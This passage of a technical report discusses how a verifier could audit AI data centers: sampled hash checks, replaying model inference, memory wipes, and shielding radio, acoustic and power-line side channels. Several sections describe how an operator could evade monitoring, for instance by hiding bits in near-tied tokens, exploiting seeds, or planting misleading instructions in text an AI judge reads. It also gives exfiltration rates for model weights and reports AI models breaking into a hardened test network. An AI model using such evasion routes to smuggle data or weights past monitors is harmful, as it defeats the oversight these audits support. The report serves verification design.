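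3. Computers in the facility hash the data again and compare the results with the verifier's hashes.
4. They rerun the declared job and compare its output with the recorded output.
5. They check the job against the rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list.
6. They compare verdicts and release one only if they agree. Both sides receive a copy. If nothing is wrong, it contains little more than the numbers of the hashes checked.

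A hash doesn't reveal what kind of data it covers, so a verifier picking blindly could use many of its checks on logins and software updates. The operator can therefore publish labels identifying which hashes cover replies, for example, or a file download. The facility checks the labels too, so the verifier doesn't have to take them on trust. The verifier can also go back to old hashes with better software, so an operator that cheats has to evade future tests as well.

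The proposed facility has at least three small clusters of computers: one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so one flaw is unlikely to affect all three. They sit inside the operator's building but aren't connected to its network, and might fill only three racks. The facility needs stricter protection than the data center around it because computers chosen by the verifier handle model weights and customers' messages, and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

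Arms inspectors have used the same idea. Two systems for checking nuclear warheads, CIVET and TRIS, analyze radiation readings in isolation and keep the sensitive measurements from the inspectors. CIVET shows them only a pass or fail result. Each system does one narrow task, while an AI evaluation facility has to run large models and new checking software, which gives an attacker many more places to look for a flaw.

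### Replay on untrusted machines

Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complicated for the verifier to inspect fully. A chip simple enough to inspect would be too slow. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* therefore divides the work. An untrusted machine, which can be identical to the operator's own servers, does the calculation. A small device that the verifier trusts feeds in the inputs and compares the result with the operator's claim.

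The trusted device never sends the fast machine the expected result, so a rigged machine can't copy the operator's answer and has to do the calculation to pass.

The verifier can check a finished reply faster than the model wrote it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a whole text at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times. The machine running this faster check needs the reply, so the trusted device must withhold something else from it, such as a fingerprint of the model's internal values that the operator recorded when the model wrote the reply.

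Withholding the answer doesn't help if the operator has rigged its servers and the replay machine the same way, because both would give the same wrong result. The verifier can guard against this by rerunning some jobs on its own, slower machine.

### How many checks are enough

If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

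1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* = 0.1% of the records break the rules and the verifier checks *n* = 3,000 of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. So if 3,000 checks find nothing, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the records break the rules. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,000 checks give the same confidence for a trillion records as for a million.

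| Checks, all clean | Violation rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of catching a 1% rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Almost certain | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Almost certain | 99.995% |

The formula assumes that the facility recognizes every violation it samples. That is reasonable for an unapproved model, since the replay would fail. It is much less safe for forbidden uses, where a person or an AI system has to judge what a conversation was for. If the judge recognizes only half of the violations, the verifier needs 6,000 checks to reach the same conclusion. The operator also controls much of the text that an AI judge reads and could plant misleading instructions in it. If that trick always works, extra checks won't help.

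The other large assumption is that all activity is on record. A secret job that sends nothing over a tapped cable has no hash for the verifier to pick. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would show that the machines had no spare time for hidden work, but this holds only if the declared jobs add up to nearly all of the site's capacity. For machines the operator says are idle, *A system overview* suggests filling the memory with random data, then demanding random pieces of it back at short notice. A machine whose memory is full can't also hold a model. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives hours.

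A rate of 0.1% can also amount to many replies. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a usage study in which the average reply was about 600 tokens long. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, the reference site could send 58 billion such replies a day, and 0.1% of them is 58 million. That may be tolerable for a rule about which model answers customers, but not for a rule against designing weapons.

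To detect large training runs, the verifier would do better to sample chip time than messages. The reference site has 144 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, and the yardstick run of 7 million hours would use nearly 5% of them. If the verifier checked about 60 randomly chosen chip-hours and found no sign of such a run, it could rule one out with 95% confidence. It would need about 185 checks if the operator spread the run over three months. Sampling chip time requires a record that accounts for every chip, which the uplink tap alone can't provide.

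### Why a replay may not match

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

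An accelerator splits large sums among thousands of small circuits. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch (the group of requests processed together), and it usually has only a tiny effect on the result. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size shifted the results by about one part in ten million at 32-bit precision and one in ten thousand at 16-bit, while repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results. One 8-bit method shifted them by up to 0.03.

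When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and with it everything the model writes afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on a large Qwen model with all deliberate randomness turned off, gave 80 different answers.

### Accepting a close match

DiFR distinguishes harmless rounding differences from real ones. Models normally choose each token partly at random, but the verifier can repeat those choices if the operator records its seeds, the starting numbers used to generate them. DiFR then measures how far each of the operator's tokens scored below the token chosen in the replay. It gives more weight to wider gaps, so a near-tie counts for little.

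Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens from each of nine setups per model. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, DiFR detected almost without error when a provider had stored the model's weights at 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to save money. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the model's memory of the conversation had been stored at 8 bits.

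The method worked less well when the verifier had to allow for several types of GPU. On the 30-billion-parameter model, it could no longer reliably detect a small increase in the randomness setting. A second version compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights. But these fingerprints show only that the text passed through the model, so an operator could generate the text another way and run it through the model afterwards.

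#### Data hidden in the replies

A verifier that accepts close matches leaves the operator some freedom to hide data in replies. When two tokens are nearly tied, the operator can send one to mean 0 or the other to mean 1, and the reply still reads normally.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated how much data would get through. They were concerned with hackers who take over a company's servers and smuggle out its model. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, their replay test limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the tokens could theoretically carry. One token from that model's vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so 0.5% is a little under 0.1 bit. In the worst case, with every GPU at the reference site answering customers, the hidden flow would be

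200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens/s × 0.1 bit = 40 Mb/s.

This is the source of the earlier estimate that a one-terabyte model could leave the site in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that their test would increase the time a theft takes from about a day to more than 200 days, but their calculation is for a service with far less traffic.

Newer tests suggest that the operator of a monitored site is particularly hard to catch. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, compared attackers who know the seeds with attackers who don't. Their test caught every attacker without the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Attackers with the seeds could find the near-ties and hide data only there. The test always caught them at 0.026 bit per token on one model, but on another it never caught them within 250 replies, even at 0.030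 bit. An operator always knows the seeds, because its servers need them to write the replies. At 0.030 bit per token, the reference site could leak 12 Mb/s, enough for a one-terabyte model in about eight days.

#### False alarms

Honest replies often fail a strict comparison. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of them, depending on the model. An earlier rule, based on the work of Rinberg and colleagues, gave an alarm at the first token that looked both unlikely and out of place. Over 250 honest replies, it gave a false alarm in 98% to 100% of trials.

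Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' own test adds up evidence across replies. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when mismatches with wide gaps are more common than usual, and falls otherwise. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long it runs, and the researchers saw none in 1,000 simulated streams of honest replies for each model.

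The guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set up the test. An operator already hiding data during setup would make its cheating look normal, which is how Kimpson's power-supply detector missed one form of hidden training. The evaluation facility should therefore produce the honest examples itself, using the same model and software as the operator.

### Reproducing the result exactly

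If the replay matches to the last bit, a single mismatch means that something is wrong. Cankaya found that ordinary inference software can already do this if the operator records five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. With all five fixed, repeated runs were identical, even on different cards of the same type, except for some models with weights compressed to whole numbers. The software for those models let parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, so the rounding changed from run to run.

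Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs. He tested it on the main building blocks of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a text of 4,000 tokens, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he compared in one block. A verifier could therefore check the operator's GPUs without owning or trusting any GPUs.

Imitating the rounding is slow, but checking only a sample of conversations keeps the work small. Cankaya's example is a daily audit of 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about 3 large server processors, and he expects imitating the rounding to multiply that by at least ten. A heavier audit of 32,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens each would need about 460 processors before that increase. (Cankaya gives 275, which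 leaves out the 60% efficiency he assumes for the smaller audit.) A single H100 could do the smaller audit's roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations in under three hours at the training speed used earlier, so an untrusted GPU with a trusted device beside it is still attractive.

#### Rounding as evidence

Exact replay can also reveal undeclared work. If the operator adds an undeclared request to a batch, the rounding in the other replies may change, and a replay at the declared batch size will then no longer match the record. This doesn't always work, because some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results in Cankaya's tests, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

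Some developers are removing the effect. DeepSeek designed the software for its V4 models to give the same result in any batch, and reports little loss of speed. An earlier attempt by Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20% of its speed. This makes replay simpler, but the replies no longer contain any trace of extra requests. Cankaya points out that an agreement could require software that does leave a trace.

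#### What exact replay leaves open

His program doesn't yet cover training, chips from other makers, or mixture-of-experts models, the type behind most leading systems. Several such models did give identical results when he reran them on GPUs. Training is harder to replay because some of its standard software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers have alternatives that don't. Exact replay is therefore closer to supporting claims about which model answered customers than about which data trained it.

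Even perfect replay leaves the operator some ways to send data out. It could try several seeds for each reply and send the version that contains the right bits, so the two sides should generate the seeds together by coin flip, as they do for packet headers. It could also pretend that a machine failed partway through a reply and use the stopping point as a signal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 real failures a day. Each could carry up to 13 bits, for a total of about 1,250 bits a day. A ten-kilobyte research answer would take about two months to send this way, compared with two milliseconds at 40 Mb/s.

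### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator prove that a particular model produced a particular output without showing anyone the model. No computer chosen by the verifier would have to handle the operator's secrets, and the two sides might not need an evaluation facility for this step. The difficulty has been the amount of computing each proof takes.

The usual benchmark is zkLLM, a system from 2024. On one A100 GPU, it took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds of preparation. Karvonen and colleagues treat this as the time needed to prove a single token and cite an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. That estimate is too high for an audit, because the auditor already has the finished reply and can check it in one pass. According to *A system overview*, the 803-second proof covered 2,048 tokens.

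At that speed, one GPU could produce about 108 proofs a day, so 28 GPUs could produce the 3,000 needed for the 0.1% limit. If the operator had to repeat the preparation for every proof, it would need 62 GPUs. *A system overview* reports that the computation needed for a proof grows with roughly the square root of the model's size. If this continued far beyond the sizes tested, a model a hundred times larger would need ten times as many GPUs, which is still well under 1% of the reference site.

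More recent work supports the same conclusion. Help Net Security reported a 72-fold overhead for FlashProve. If that also applied to the models at the reference site, proving 3,000 replies a day would take about as much computing as answering 216,000, and the site answers tens of billions. Speed is therefore no longer the main objection to using these proofs in sampled audits.

These proofs work with whole numbers, while accelerators round fractions, so many systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip did. That difference again leaves room for near-ties and hidden data. A proof could in principle reproduce the chip's rounding exactly, but nobody has shown a practical way to do this. Systems like zkLLM hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, which many companies keep secret. The verifier would also still need a separate way to judge whether a conversation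 broke the rules.

### Keeping the records

For as long as the agreement requires, the operator must keep enough data to answer any challenge, though privacy law may limit how long it can keep customers' messages. For exact replay, it must also keep the seeds, batch sizes and every version of the models and software it has used.

Most of the €45 million a year estimated earlier for the reference site's drives would go on storing the labels around each token, which the operator could rebuild when needed. If it stored only the tokens, at four bytes each, a year of replies would fit on drives costing about €0.9 million. Prompts were nine times as long as replies in the usage study, so storing both would cost about €9 million.

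With exact replay, the operator could delete the replies and regenerate them on demand, but this would save only about a tenth of the space. The operator would also have to reproduce the original packets, because the hashes depend on how the data was grouped when it was sent. Ordinary networking software divides data into packets slightly differently each time.

Backups matter because missing data counts as a failed check. An operator that lost 0.1% of its records to broken drives would fail about three checks in an audit of 3,000, even if it had followed every rule.

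### When a check fails

*A system overview* distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data matches but the replay gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job, recorded a setting wrongly or had a technical fault. If the facility's own computers disagree, no verdict leaves the facility and the two sides have to find out why.

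The design leaves the investigation to negotiators. A sensible first step would be to repeat the replay inside the facility on different machines, which would expose most faults in the facility's equipment. The size of the mismatch can also suggest a cause. Cankaya found that changing the numerical precision had the largest effect, followed by changing the software for one part of the model, the type of chip and then the batch size. The facility could try likely alternatives until one reproduces the output exactly.

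An exact match doesn't necessarily clear the operator. If it declared a batch of 32 requests but the output matches a batch of 33, the log may be wrong, or the operator may have run an undeclared request. The facility should ask for the missing request and check other batches from the same server. A faulty log would probably overstate some batch sizes and understate others, while undeclared requests would always make the real batch larger than the declared one.

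Unexplained failures also weaken the statistics. If technical faults cause one check in 1,000 to fail at a compliant site, an audit of 3,000 checks has only about a 5% chance of finding no failures. With three unexplained failures, the verifier can rule out only violation rates above about 0.26%, compared with 0.1% if there were none.

The operator has its own reason to limit disputes. A computer chosen by the verifier could disagree on purpose and leak one bit each time, since both sides can see when there is no verdict. Further requests for data also expose more of the operator's secrets to the facility. The parties should therefore agree beforehand how many disagreements to allow per month and how much more data the facility can demand after each kind of failure.

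## Closing routes that bypass the taps

A network tap proves little if data can leave the site another way. If the operator of the reference site trained a secret model and sent it out over a hidden fiber, every hash in the tap's record would still pass its check, because the tapped cables would have carried only legitimate traffic. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for a guarded site and don't try to solve the problem of secret communication devices.

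Engineers call these other routes side channels. The main published plan for closing them in existing data centers is *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released in May 2026. The plan is based on three weeks of desk research, and nobody has tested it at a working site.

### The routes

| Route | Scale of the problem | Main defenses |
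|---|---|---|
| Undeclared cables | An optical fiber is under a millimeter thick and fits inside almost any solid object; a declared fiber can also carry extra signals that the tap doesn't read | Inspections; verifier's equipment that receives the light and sends out a fresh copy |
| Radio | 100 kb/s through 15 cm of concrete, using only ordinary memory chips | Metal enclosures, jamming, radio sensors |
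| Sound | 180 kb/s across 6 meters of air; 17 Mb/s through a steel plate | Gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts, noise, sensors |
| Power lines | 1 kb/s with software alone; several Mb/s with added hardware | Filters, noise on the cable |
| Cooling systems | Pipes and water can carry both sound and electrical signals, at an estimated hundreds of kb/s or more | Grounded pipes, a break in the column of water |
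| Carried devices | A storage drive in someone's pocket | Searches, guards, cameras, memory wipes |

Hidden hardware makes most of these routes faster, but ordinary equipment leaks too. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) describes how researchers used an antenna hidden in a bag to pick up stray signals from GPUs up to six meters away. They worked out the models' layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy, though this falls well short of copying the weights. Shielding would therefore also protect the operator's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends dealing with radio and power lines first, because they can carry the most data.

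A person can carry far more data out of a building than a weak radio signal can. Taking out a one-terabyte drive once a month averages 3 Mb/s. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists planted portable devices among the ways to attack AI sites. Sites therefore need guards and searches as much as they need shielding.

### How shielding and noise cap the data rate

The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, sets a maximum speed for any leak:

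*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the maximum number of bits per second. *B* is the width of the range of frequencies in use, in hertz. *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise at the receiver. A leak is fast when it uses a wide range of frequencies and its signal is much stronger than the noise. Shielding lowers *S*/*N* by weakening the signal, and jamming lowers it by adding noise.

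The table shows a made-up radio leak that uses 1 GHz of frequencies.

| Defense | Signal compared with noise | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times as strong | 6.7 Gb/s |
| A shield that weakens the signal by 50 dB (100,000 times) | One thousandth as strong | 1.4 Mb/s |
| The same shield, plus 35 dB more noise at the receiver | About one three-millionth as strong | 460 b/s |

Shielding has little effect while the signal is strong. Cutting the signal from 1,000 times the noise to 100 times lowers the maximum data rate by only a third. Once the signal is much weaker than the noise, a tenfold cut in the signal also cuts the rate tenfold.

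The last row of the table assumes that the noise reaches the receiver at full strength. If the jammer is inside an enclosure and the receiver is outside, the walls weaken the noise as much as the signal. The verifier can then count on the wall or the jammer, whichever is more effective, but not both. The institute's formula counts both in full, which can be right for a receiver in a neighboring rack but overstates the protection against one outside the enclosure.

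The operator must not be able to predict the jamming noise, or it could subtract that noise from the receiver's signal. The verifier knows the noise, so its equipment can subtract it from its own sensor's signal and listen for hidden transmitters. Ordinary radios have weakened their own noise about 8,000-fold this way. The equipment can also listen while the jammer is switched off for moments too short for the operator to react to. A hidden transmitter therefore can't turn up its power without a high risk of detection.

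Each route can still leak some data after countermeasures are applied, and these leaks add up. Power filters have to let the 60 Hz supply through, and commercial models also leave several kilohertz above it open. *Suppressing Side Channels* calculates that one cable with 10 kHz open could carry 10 to 67 kb/s, so a pod with 64 power cables could leak 640 kb/s to 4.3 Mb/s. The institute expects added noise to reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable. At 50 b/s each, the 64 cables would still leak 3.2 kb/s in total.

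### What a slow leak still permits

The institute doesn't try to stop every leak. It aims to hold them to a few kilobits a second, which is far cheaper. At 5 kb/s, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to send:

70 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 5,000 b/s ≈ 112 million seconds ≈ 3.5 years.

Smaller files are much easier to smuggle out.

| What leaves the site | Size | Time at 5 kb/s |
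|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.05 seconds |
| A short research answer | 10 kilobytes | 16 seconds |
| A file of changes to a model that the recipient already has | 50 megabytes | 22 hours |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years |
| A very large model | 1 terabyte | 51 years |

A limit of 5 kb/s is strong protection against moving a whole model or training one model across several pods, but much weaker protection against forbidden uses. At 17 bits per token, 5 kb/s can carry about 290 tokens a second, or about 42,000 replies of 600 tokens a day. This is a tiny share of the reference site's output, but it would be plenty for a small team designing a weapon or planning a cyberattack.

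The limit also has to apply to the whole building. If each of the reference site's 780 pods could leak 5 kb/s, the total would be 3.9 Mb/s, enough to leak the 70-billion-parameter model in 40 hours. Data hidden in model replies counts toward the same limit. As long as replay accepts close matches, that route alone could carry megabits a second, and the verifier would gain little by shielding the other routes to cut their leakage to kilobits a second.

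### The proposed retrofit

The institute's example design surrounds a pod of eight NVIDIA Blackwell racks, which hold 576 GPUs.

- Sheet metal covers at least five sides of the pod. Cables, air and water enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and more sheet metal separates the racks.
- Jammers point at the racks, and antennas behind them listen for hidden transmitters.
- Filters on the power cables block high frequencies. A device on each cable adds noise at the frequencies that the filter lets through.
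- Where fibers leave the pod, the verifier's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and then back to new light. This removes anything hidden in properties of the light that normal traffic doesn't use.
- Cooling water falls through the air inside a clear plastic tank, which interrupts sound and would expose a cable hidden in the pipe. Grounding the water removes electrical signals.
- Racks stand apart from each other on vibration-absorbing mounts. A tempered glass plate under each rack shatters if anyone drills up from below.

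Unannounced inspections back up the equipment. Inspectors could switch on a jammer inside an enclosure and measure how much of its signal gets out, or X-ray a component and compare it with a trusted sample. They could also remove a few machines and take them apart, though ten racks at $4 million each would cost $40 million. If the operator had rigged a tenth of the racks and every teardown found the hidden part, ten teardowns would have a 65% chance of catching at least one rigged rack. If only one rack in a hundred was rigged, the chance would fall to 10%. Testing cheaper parts that make good hiding places, such as power supplies and network cards, would allow much larger samples.

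#### Cost

The institute estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the eight racks. Power filters probably account for most of this, since the steel costs only a few hundred dollars per pod. At the reference site, where each pod costs $12 million, the same parts would cost 0.3% to 1.25% of the pod price, or $27–117 million for the whole site.

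These figures leave out guards and destroyed racks. A site that trains models would also need to convert the light on every fast link between pods, which the figures can't cover. The institute expects the transceivers to cost up to several percent of the servers' price, and the conversion would delay traffic between accelerators.

#### Doubts about a quick retrofit

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to protect AI companies from the most capable state spies. It calls for many of the same measures, including shielded racks, filtered power and a ban on wireless devices. But Thiergart and colleagues are less hopeful about timing, warning that companies can't retrofit these capabilities at short notice and have to plan them years ahead.

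The disagreement is partly about how much leakage is acceptable. A site built to the draft standard has to keep out spies who need to succeed only once, while a monitored site can tolerate a slow leak as long as the verifier is likely to catch serious cheating. But monitoring is harder in another way, because the operator may want the shielding to fail and has its own staff repairing the machines inside, whereas a company following the draft standard wants its shielding to work.

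Several parts of the institute's design also need development. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB, but the institute acknowledges that an AI pod would struggle to match that because of its openings for air, power and fiber. *A system overview* notes that workers assemble and test most high-grade power filters by hand, in small numbers. It also says engineers still have to show in hardware that jamming with pauses for listening works for this purpose.

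A planner can't rely on existing standards to fill these gaps. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), current standards rarely recommend adequate controls on stray signals except at classified sites. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance for AI data centers in 2026 but left the building, power and cooling to a related project.

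If time is short, the institute would first defend against leaks that need no hidden hardware, mainly those through radio and power lines, and add other defenses as factories increase production.

### Cooling, repairs and fire

An enclosure has to contain radio waves while letting out a great deal of heat. An H100 server can draw about 10 kW, so an air-cooled pod of 32 servers gives off about 320 kW. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, the pod needs about 18 cubic meters of air a second, roughly enough to fill a small bedroom. Metal honeycomb lets air through and blocks most radio waves, but the honeycomb and the bends in the ducts resist the flow, so the operator would need stronger fans or larger ducts. The operator should test one enclosed pod at full load before ordering hundreds.

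Liquid-cooled racks need less air, but the open water tank would release the pressure in their cooling loops, which are normally sealed. Each pod would then need another pump, and dirt that gets into the tank could clog the narrow channels that cool the chips. Power filters add some heat. Power Systems Design, a trade publication, warns that they also take up space and cause leakage currents, which electricians have to allow for when setting safety cut-offs.

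Repairs would regularly break the enclosure's seal. If the reference site had 100 hardware failures a day and a tenth needed a technician, someone would open an enclosure about ten times a day. A small entry chamber with two doors that can't both be open at once would keep the shield closed. Thiergart and colleagues require similar chambers at every entrance to their secure areas, mainly to stop people from following each other in. The operator could also group minor repairs into fewer visits. A broken drive sent out for repair is also a carried device, so staff should wipe or destroy it on site.

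The institute's proposal doesn't deal with fire. Metal walls could keep smoke away from the room's detectors and stop sprinklers or fire-suppressing gas from reaching the racks. Each enclosure would need its own detectors and suppression, with wires and pipes that don't create a new route for data. Thiergart and colleagues say that openings for fire suppression must leave the barrier intact, but they allow shielded windows where safety codes demand them. Doors must open from the inside without power, and jammers should shut off in an emergency so that firefighters' radios work. After the emergency, the verifier could inspect and wipe the pod before it goes back into service.

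### Rack, pod or building

| Perimeter | What it stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each rack | Racks exchanging data in secret | The most enclosures, and every fast link between racks crosses a boundary |
| Each pod | Pods exchanging data in secret | Pods that share work send a lot of traffic across the boundary |
| The building | Secret contact with the outside world | Pods can still exchange data without using the tapped links; staff, deliveries and large openings are hard to control |

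Where barriers are needed depends on which taps the agreement relies on. An uplink tap needs a secure building, because data leaving by any other route would bypass it. A limit on training between pods also needs a barrier around each pod, because the operator could otherwise connect pods secretly. The pod barrier doesn't have to be perfect, since a 5 kb/s leak is one two-hundredth of the 1 Mb/s cap that Scher and Thiergart suggested for links between pods.

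At a site that only answers users, a pod is a natural unit to enclose, because it can hold a complete model and needs only a few gigabits a second of bandwidth to the outside. Some operators use one pod to read prompts and another to write replies, with heavy traffic between them. They could put both pods in one enclosure or rearrange the work so that each pod does both jobs. For training, *A system overview* suggests a perimeter around the whole cluster used for the run, or smaller perimeters with taps on the fast links that cross them.

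Rack enclosures would be hard to justify at the reference site, which would need more than 6,000 of them if each pod fills eight racks. It would be sensible to secure the building first, then try enclosures on a few pods, extending them to the rest only if the agreement depends on what passes between pods.

### Memory wipes

A memory wipe erases everything a machine holds, including any secret model or half-finished training run. The operator then reloads the approved software over tapped cables, which gives the verifier a record of what the machine started with. Regular wipes also make slow hidden connections less useful, because the operator has to start smuggling data in again after each one. At 5 kilobits per second, an operator could bring in only 1.6 gigabytes between monthly wipes.

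The verifier can't take the operator's word that the memory is empty. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a method that Amodo Design is testing. The operator fills the memory with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting value that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations. If the machine has kept other data in one of those locations, it can't recalculate the missing number before the deadline. In the tests, a processor could calculate about 41,000 hashes within a one-millisecond deadline, but recalculating a missing number took at least 65,536 hashes.

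Amodo wiped more than 1.9 of the 2 gigabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with its attached drive. Using speeds measured on H200 hardware, samdorey estimates that wiping a newer GB200 server would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Disks take longer to wipe. One drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160 over a full wipe, and at that speed the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take more than a day.

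A 24-hour wipe of the whole reference site would waste about $6.4 million of machine time, at the earlier figure of $265,000 an hour, and a 43-minute wipe about $190,000. Frequent wipes are therefore practical only if the servers have no disks of their own or engineers find a faster way to erase the disks. Shared storage would need a separate check, though a storage tap would record any model that the operator moved there before the wipe.

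All the memory that machines can reach has to be full at the same moment, or the operator could move its secret data around during the wipe. Wiping one pod at a time would keep the rest of the site running, but staff would first have to disconnect that pod from every other machine. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey leaves how to wipe them to later work.

Some space on each machine also has to stay unwiped to hold the software that runs the wipe. samdorey expects this to be less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes). Across the reference site's 25,000 servers, that could add up to 27 terabytes, enough to hide a very large model split into pieces. The verifier would need to check that this space holds only the approved wiping software, for instance by having the machines start from a copy that the verifier supplies and inspects.

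## Admitting outside equipment and inspectors to a secured site

Nearly every method described so far brings the verifier's inspectors or equipment, such as taps, jammers and replay computers, into the operator's building. The people responsible for keeping spies out have good reasons to refuse.

### The security chief's objection

In 2024, the research institute RAND published a five-level security scale for AI companies. A site at the top level, SL5, should withstand most of the highest-priority attacks by the most capable states. RAND judged that companies would need government help to reach that level.

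A security chief working toward SL5 tries to reduce the number of devices, suppliers and people that can reach the models, but a retrofit adds to all three. At the reference site, tapping every link would add about 250,000 splitters, along with recorders, jammers and perhaps three racks of evaluation computers. Outsiders would visit regularly to check the equipment.

Any of these parts could arrive already rigged. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, lists suppliers, vendor connections, cooling systems and building-management software among the risks from foreign adversaries. Visitors and employees also pose risks. According to Feldman's *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026), a technician with regular access could get past keycard doors and cameras and swap a component for one that sends data elsewhere. In October 2026, the newsletter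 writer thezvi noted in *AI #190* that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug.

The inspectorate would also become a target. If it used the same tap at ten companies, a single flaw in the tap would expose all ten. A third country could attack the inspectorate instead of the companies, and might find survey records showing where every cable runs.

The security objection to outside equipment is weaker at sites that already admit many outsiders. Feldman describes data centers where several companies rent racks in the same building and short-term contractors constantly swap servers. An operator that accepts those conditions has little basis for rejecting a glass splitter as too dangerous.

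### What $168 of hacking can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently measured how easy skilled intrusion has become. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

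GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favored the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection. The network was small, with no real users, and had automated defenses but no security team to respond to alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

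A router error in the test let the models reach protected servers directly, so they started from what AISI called "a position of assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This flaw makes the test more relevant to a retrofit, because a hacked monitoring device inside a data center would give an attacker a similar start.

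The result matters most for equipment that runs ordinary software, such as recorders built from servers and the computers in the evaluation facility. A glass splitter has no software to attack. The low price of hacking also helps the operator, who could run about 1,000 attacks of this kind on a copy of the verifier's gateway before admitting the gateway to the site. These tests would cost $168,000, less than a fifth of the price of the uplink tap's parts.

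### Making the equipment safer

#### Fixed-function devices

A fixed-function device does one job and can't load new software. Engineers could build the uplink gateway this way, with its instructions in read-only memory, no operating system and no remote login. An attacker on the internet could still send it malformed packets, because all uplink traffic passes through it. The gateway should therefore accept so few packet formats that both sides can check how it responds to each. However, correcting a mistake would mean replacing a part by hand.

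#### One-way links

A one-way link has a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no return fiber. If the verifier's recorder sends its hashes out over such a link, nobody can use the link to break in.

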